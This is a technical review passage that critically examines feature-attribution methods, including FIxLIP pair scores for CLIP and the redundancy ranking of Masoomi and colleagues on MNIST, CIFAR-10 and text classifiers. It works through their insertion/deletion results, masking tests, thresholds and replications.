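The trade-off between the two curves in the toy model comes from forcing the explanation into a single order. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, extend the tests to explanations that also score pairs. They study models such as CLIP, which rate how well an image matches a caption, and their features are image patches and pieces of the caption's text. Their explanation, FIxLIP, predicts the model's score for any set $M$ of visible features:

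$$\hat u(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}.$$

For each size $k$, the test runs the model on the set of $k$ features with the highest predicted score and on the set with the lowest. The outputs on the highest-scoring sets form the insertion curve, and the outputs on the lowest-scoring sets form the deletion curve. If the explanation has no pair scores, sorting the features by score produces these sets, and the curves are the ordinary ones.

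With $e_0 = 0$, scores of 0.7 for each ear and 0.3 for the tail, and a pair score of −0.7 for the two ears, the formula reproduces the toy model exactly. The highest-scoring sets of each size are one ear, then an ear and the tail, then everything, so the insertion sum is 2.7. For deletion, the lowest-scoring pair is the two ears (0.7) and the lowest-scoring single patch is the tail (0.3), so the sum is $0.7 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.0$. The best sums a single ranking can reach are 2.7 for insertion and 1.3 for deletion, and no ranking achieves both. The pair scores do better because the sets don't have to be nested. In deletion, the test first covers the tail, then uncovers it and covers both ears.

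On 1,000 images with captions, Baniecki and colleagues found that FIxLIP had a larger area between the curves than methods that score only single features. It also identified features whose removal made the match between image and caption stronger. They fitted the explanation to random masks that keep each feature with probability $p$. Setting $p$ to 0.7 improved the part of the curves where less than half of the input was covered, and setting it to 0.3 improved the rest. The choice of masks can therefore make an explanation do better on one part of the curve and worse on another.

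The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. A CLIP model with 196 image patches and 30 pieces of text has 25,425 pairs, so for large inputs the method scores only some of them, such as the pairs among the 72 features with the strongest individual scores. This could leave out features whose individual scores are low because they are redundant. Finding the exact best set of each size is also too slow, so the method uses a greedy search. Pair scores cannot describe every kind of redundancy. For the dog whose face can be replaced only by the body and tail together, an exact formula also needs a term for all three patches.

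## How the redundancy ranking scored on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Masoomi and colleagues compared the redundancy ranking with other methods on seven datasets, two of them image datasets, using insertion and deletion curves and several masking tests of their own. In their abstract for ICLR 2022, a machine learning conference, they claim their method outperforms the state of the art on CIFAR-10 and five other datasets. Their detailed results support a narrower claim, that the redundancy ranking did much better than some competing methods but no better than ordinary Shapley values estimated by sampling.

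### The set-up

For CIFAR-10, Masoomi and colleagues trained a ResNet18 that reached 89.8 per cent test accuracy. For MNIST, they trained a small network with two convolutional layers that reached 99.0 per cent. They used the SLIC algorithm to divide each CIFAR-10 image into 255 superpixels and each MNIST image into 196. They explained the models' predictions on 500 test images from each dataset and drew 1,000 random orders per feature to fill the matrix of conditional influence.

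Every method used a baseline pixel value of zero, so that the results would reflect how each method computes its scores and not its choice of baseline. On MNIST, zero is black. The CIFAR-10 network normalises its input, which usually means subtracting the average colour, so zero is black if the masking was done before that step and close to the average colour if it was done afterwards. The paper does not specify the order.

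They tested only one trained network per dataset. They argue that their method avoids problems of data variability because it involves no training, but the network it explains is trained. In the overinterpretation experiments, a second ResNet18 trained the same way as the first correctly classified only a quarter of the first one's sufficient subsets, so results from a single network may not hold for others.

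### A tie on insertion and deletion

The average areas under the curves were as follows:

| Method | CIFAR-10 insertion | CIFAR-10 deletion | MNIST insertion | MNIST deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy ranking, sampled | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Redundancy ranking, KernelSHAP version | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
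| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The redundancy ranking and the sampled Shapley value have the same areas to two decimals on both image datasets. They also tie on the other five datasets, which contain film reviews, gene activity and survey or census answers.

The two methods may have ranked the superpixels in nearly the same order, or in different orders that scored equally well. The rank correlation between the two orders would distinguish these cases, but Masoomi and colleagues do not report it. Similar orders seem more likely, because both methods average the same marginal contributions and differ only in that the redundancy ranking gives more weight to those a feature makes when many others are already visible.

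A tie would also be nearly automatic if the figures came from personalised PageRank, which almost reproduces the Shapley ranking on images with hundreds of features. Both versions were tried, and the tables do not show which one produced the figures.

### Why the other methods scored so low

GNNExplainer was a weak competitor because it explains networks that take a graph as input. An ordinary image classifier ignores the edges of a graph, so changing them gives GNNExplainer no information, as Masoomi and colleagues acknowledge. Its insertion and deletion areas are equal. A random order should also give nearly equal areas, because the $k$ features visible during insertion are just as random as the $k$ features that remain during deletion. Its scores, about 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on MNIST, therefore give a rough idea of how an uninformative ranking performs.

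The Shapley interaction index did worse than chance on deletion, scoring 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.52 on MNIST, where lower is better. This is probably because Masoomi and colleagues ranked the features by running the same PageRank algorithm on the index's matrix. In the dog photograph, the index is −0.7 for the two ears and 0 for every other pair. If the photograph also contained a patch of sky, its index with every other feature would be 0, so PageRank would rank it above both ears. The ranking therefore places important features that overlap below features that have no effect.

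The Shapley–Taylor index also had only 200 samples for each matrix entry, compared with 1,000 for the redundancy ranking. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that a method needs directional scores to rank features well.

### Masking the lowest-ranked half

Masoomi and colleagues also masked the lowest-ranked features and measured post-hoc accuracy, which is how often the model keeps its original prediction. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

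| Method | 10% of features masked | 50% of features masked |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy ranking | 99.4 ± 0.3 | 93.0 ± 1.1 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 99.0 ± 0.4 | 92.4 ± 1.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 86.6 ± 1.0 | 54.9 ± 1.4 |
| L2X | 71.4 ± 2.0 | 23.2 ± 1.9 |
| Shapley interaction index | 70.2 ± 2.0 | 32.8 ± 2.1 |

L2X trains a separate network to pick the most informative features. The paper labels the "±" figures as standard deviations, but they match the standard error over 500 images, except for KernelSHAP, where they are smaller. For an accuracy of 93 per cent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.93 \times 0.07 / 500} \approx 1.1$ percentage points. The matching figures therefore reflect uncertainty about the average over images, but not uncertainty from the choice of network.

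With half of the features masked, the redundancy ranking scored 93.0 per cent (465 images) and the other method 92.4 per cent (462 images), a difference of three images. Both methods explained the same images, so the evidence for the redundancy ranking would be strongest if their results differed on only three. Even then, if neither method were better, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance one time in four.

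CIFAR-10 is the only one of the seven datasets where the redundancy ranking and the Shapley ranking differ in this test. On MNIST, both rankings and L2X kept 100 per cent of predictions with half of the image masked, and KernelSHAP kept 99.9 per cent, so the test was too easy to separate good rankings. These results do not show that the redundancy ranking is better or worse than the Shapley ranking.

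### The KernelSHAP versions

The KernelSHAP version of the redundancy ranking clearly beat ordinary KernelSHAP on CIFAR-10, with an insertion area of 0.65 against 0.48 and a deletion area of 0.08 against 0.17. But the sampled versions tied, which suggests that the gap has more to do with how accurately each method estimates its scores than with redundancy giving a better ranking.

Masoomi and colleagues doubled the default number of samples for their own version of KernelSHAP, because the matrix discards about half of the information in each column, but kept the default for the ordinary version. According to the SHAP package's documentation, the default is 2,048 model runs plus twice the number of features. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, that is 2,558 runs, or 5,116 after doubling. The sampling version of the matrix uses 510,000 runs for the same photograph. Seldon, a software company, gives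 the same default in its guide *KernelSHAP* and encourages users to try other values to balance accuracy against running time.

The SHAP package also applies a feature-selection penalty by default, which can set small scores to exactly zero. Features that score zero are tied, so their order is arbitrary. These ties would do particular harm when the lowest half of the ranking is masked, and they could help explain why KernelSHAP kept only 54.9 per cent of predictions. The published algorithm for the redundancy version fits all features without such a penalty. Masoomi and colleagues don't test either explanation, and the package's defaults may have been different when they ran their experiments. A fair comparison would compute both rankings from the same masked images, with the penalty switched off.

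### The test of direction

A tie between rankings doesn't rule out that the redundancy graph contains other useful information. The graph divides features into sinks, which other features make redundant, and sources, which no other feature makes redundant. Masoomi and colleagues masked all the sinks in each image and measured post-hoc accuracy, then did the same with all the sources. They ran this test with both versions of their method:

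| Dataset and version | Sinks, share of features | Accuracy with sinks masked | Sources, share of features | Accuracy with sources masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sampling | 6.2% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10, KernelSHAP | 10.4% | 82.6% | 89.6% | 19.4% |
| MNIST, sampling | 77.7% | 100.0% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST, KernelSHAP | 13.6% | 100.0% | 86.4% | 17.6% |

They conclude that the sinks are redundant given the sources, and that the sources contain information the prediction needs. On CIFAR-10, the difference between 94.6 and 15.0 per cent is less decisive than it looks, because the sink mask covers about 16 of the 255 superpixels and the source mask covers about 239. A random mask of 239 superpixels would almost certainly destroy the prediction too, since the deletion curve for an uninformative order averages only about 0.15 over its whole length.

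The sinks on CIFAR-10 also seem a poor choice of features to mask. Masking them changed the prediction on 27 of 500 images, although they made up an average of only 6.2 per cent of features. Masking the lowest 10 per cent of the redundancy ranking changed it on three. Some of the images may have had far more than 6.2 per cent of their area masked, but these results are no reason to prefer the graph to the ranking for choosing what to mask.

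A matched comparison would mask the same number of features on both sides of each image. It would also need to match them by influence, because features that others make redundant tend to be weak in the first place. Suppose that $u$ is monotone and feature $i$ is redundant given $j$. For any set $T$ that contains neither,

$$u(T \cup \{i\}) \le u(T \cup \{i, j\}) = u(T \cup \{j\}).$$

Feature $j$ is therefore worth at least as much as $i$ in every context, so its Shapley value is at least as high. Even a test with masks of equal size could therefore succeed just because the sources have higher Shapley values, and those values can be computed without the matrix.

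The useful control is to mask other features with about the same Shapley values as the sinks. Suppose an ear and a tail both have a Shapley value of 0.2, but the ear is redundant given the face and nothing can replace the tail. Covering the ear leaves the score unchanged, while covering the tail lowers it by 0.2. If masking the sinks consistently lowered the score less than masking the control features, the graph would provide information that the Shapley values don't.

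Of the seven datasets, the sinks and sources are closest in size in a survey about drug use with only six features. The sinks made up 43.5 per cent of the features and the sources 56.5 per cent. Masking the sinks left all predictions unchanged, while masking the sources left 48.5 per cent unchanged. This supports the claim about direction better than the CIFAR-10 result does, but the data are not images and the test does not match the features by influence.

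### Blank backgrounds on MNIST

The difference in mask size does not explain the MNIST result with sampling. Masking 77.7 per cent of the features left every prediction unchanged, while masking the remaining 22.3 per cent left only 13.4 per cent of predictions unchanged. The method clearly separated the part of the image that matters from the rest, though on MNIST that can mean little more than separating the digit from its background.

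As Covert and colleagues pointed out, covering a black area with a black baseline leaves the image unchanged. Every marginal contribution of a black superpixel is therefore zero, and so is its conditional influence given any other feature. Black superpixels would count as redundant with any classifier, so their redundancy isn't evidence of how this network works.

Most of a typical MNIST image is black, so the background probably accounts for most of the 77.7 per cent. Masoomi et al. observe that images with uniform backgrounds have more redundancy. In the example images, the highest scores fall on the object and its key areas. Masoomi et al. find this plausible, but an ordinary Shapley map would also leave a black background dark.

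The KernelSHAP version marked only 13.6 per cent of MNIST features as sinks, or about 27 superpixels instead of 152, probably because the two versions treat exact zeros differently. In the sampling version, a thousand contributions of zero add up to exactly zero. The KernelSHAP version estimates each entry with a regression on a limited number of masked images, so a black superpixel usually gets a small non-zero value from noise. With a threshold of $10^{-5}$, even very slight noise is enough to make that superpixel look non-redundant. The threshold therefore means something different in each version, and neither percentage measures how redundant MNIST digits are.

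A baseline that does not already appear in the image, such as grey or random noise, would help to test this. Covering the black areas would then change the picture, so they would not count as redundant by default. Reporting redundancy only among superpixels that contain part of the digit would also show whether the network can do without one stroke when another is visible, which the published figures do not show.

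### Masking members of interchangeable groups

Masoomi and colleagues tested mutual redundancy separately. For each image, they used the graph to find groups of interchangeable features. They masked more and more random members of each group until only one was left, and measured post-hoc accuracy at each step. They report that masking any number of members barely changed accuracy with the sampling version of their method.

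On images, this test has the same weakness as the previous one. It stops while one member of the group is still visible, so a group of black patches passes as easily as a group of dog ears. Masking the whole group as well would distinguish them, because the score would fall only for the ears.

They ran the same test on groups derived from the symmetric interaction indices, and accuracy fell much more. They conclude that direction is critical for finding mutually redundant features. But mutual redundancy is symmetric, so it would be surprising if finding it required a directional method.

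A better explanation is that they misread the interaction indices. They treated a value near zero as a sign of redundancy, as in their own matrix, but a zero interaction index means that two features do not affect each other. In the three-patch example, the index is 0 for the tail and either ear, so the algorithm would link the tail to both ears and put all three patches in one group. Keeping only one of them would lower the score from 1.0 to 0.7 or 0.3. Finding interchangeable features with an index would require a different rule, such as looking for pairs whose overlap equals the separate effect of each feature.

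### Sensitivity to the threshold

These results all depend on the threshold of $10^{-5}$, and Masoomi and colleagues note that the ideal value depends on how much redundancy a dataset contains. They describe CIFAR-10 as having inherently low mutual redundancy, with a higher threshold enlarging the interchangeable groups until masking them lowers accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the threshold is very small compared with the entries of the matrix and their sampling error. The 255 Shapley values add up to at most about 1, so they average no more than 0.004. Conditional influence counts only about half of the orders, so a typical entry is around 0.002, or 200 times the threshold. If a superpixel had no influence on average but its contributions varied by about 0.01 from one order to the next, the sampling error of its entries with 1,000 orders would be about 0.0002, or 20 times the threshold. It would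 usually fail the test despite being redundant. This may be why the method marked only 6.2 per cent of the CIFAR-10 features as sinks.

### Running time

Filling the matrix by sampling took 218 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 116 seconds per MNIST image on an Nvidia V100 GPU, or about 30 hours and 16 hours for 500 images. The KernelSHAP version took 2.5 and 1.5 seconds per image, so it was about 87 times faster on CIFAR-10, but it lowered the insertion area from 0.75 to 0.65.

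Sampling ordinary Shapley values took 140 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 57 on MNIST, while ordinary KernelSHAP took 0.65 and 0.34 seconds. On both datasets, the redundancy ranking took longer than the method it was built on, and the two got the same curves when both used sampling. The extra time produces a matrix that can show which features replace one another, but it doesn't improve the ranking's score. The symmetric methods took from 101 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for the Shapley interaction index to 6,267 seconds for Shapley excess, which compares the value of a group with the sum of its members' values.

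### Replications and later uses

Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, ran the redundancy ranking independently, but on text. They used two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, and Yelp, whose reviews are longer. For each review, they deleted the 20 per cent of words that a method ranked highest and measured the average drop in the probability of the predicted class, so a larger drop is better:

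| Method | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, RoBERTa | Yelp, BERT | Yelp, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy ranking | 0.079 | 0.092 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| Lu and colleagues, padding baseline | 0.148 | 0.166 | 0.111 | 0.061 |
| Lu and colleagues, random words | 0.193 | 0.429 | 0.115 | 0.103 |

The redundancy ranking did worse than Lu and colleagues' own method in all four settings. It beat the symmetric interaction index in two settings and lost to it in the other two, whereas Masoomi and colleagues found that it won by a wide margin on images. Lu and colleagues attribute their results to noisy entries in the matrix. For example, the model classified the review "you might not buy the ideas" as negative, which the word "not" should support, but the entries for "not" and "might" were negative in both directions.

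The experiment gives little evidence on whether demoting redundant features is a good idea. Deleting the highest-ranked words lowers the score of any ranking that puts the second copy of a word low, because the copy stays in the text. Lu and colleagues also did not include ordinary Shapley values, so they could not check the tie.

Their method also provides no evidence for the value of direction. It measures how much one word's contribution changes when another is present, averaged over sets with weights that depend only on set size. For two single words, the exact score would be the same in both directions. In their published matrix for the same review, "you" and "might" score 0.0545 in one direction and 0.0107 in the other. Differences like this must come from sampling, which they limited to 500 draws.

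Masoomi and colleagues also applied the ranking to biology. They averaged the matrices separately for smokers and non-smokers in a lung-disease study, ranked 1,077 genes with PageRank, and checked whether the top genes belonged to known biological pathways. The only significant pathway involved macrophages, a type of immune cell that smoking affects. It was significant in both groups, so the result does not show that the ranking identifies what distinguishes smokers from non-smokers.

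A limited search of work up to October 2026 found no independent replication of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, and no test of the redundancy ranking on an ImageNet classifier or a vision transformer. Baniecki and colleagues come closest, but they compare conditional influence with their own measure only in theory, for a function of two features. Their experiments with ImageNet photographs and CLIP models use other methods and treat caption words, rather than image patches, as the players, which keeps the number of players small enough to compute exact Shapley values.

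Computation alone doesn't explain the gap. With 196 patches per photograph, the sampling version would need 392,000 model runs per image, which is a lot for a large network. But the KernelSHAP version would need about 4,900, less than three times the average of 1,736 that greedy search used in the ImageNet comparison by Gu and colleagues. Masoomi and colleagues have published their code, so it would be practical to run a test on photographs at that scale, with matched masks and a baseline other than black.
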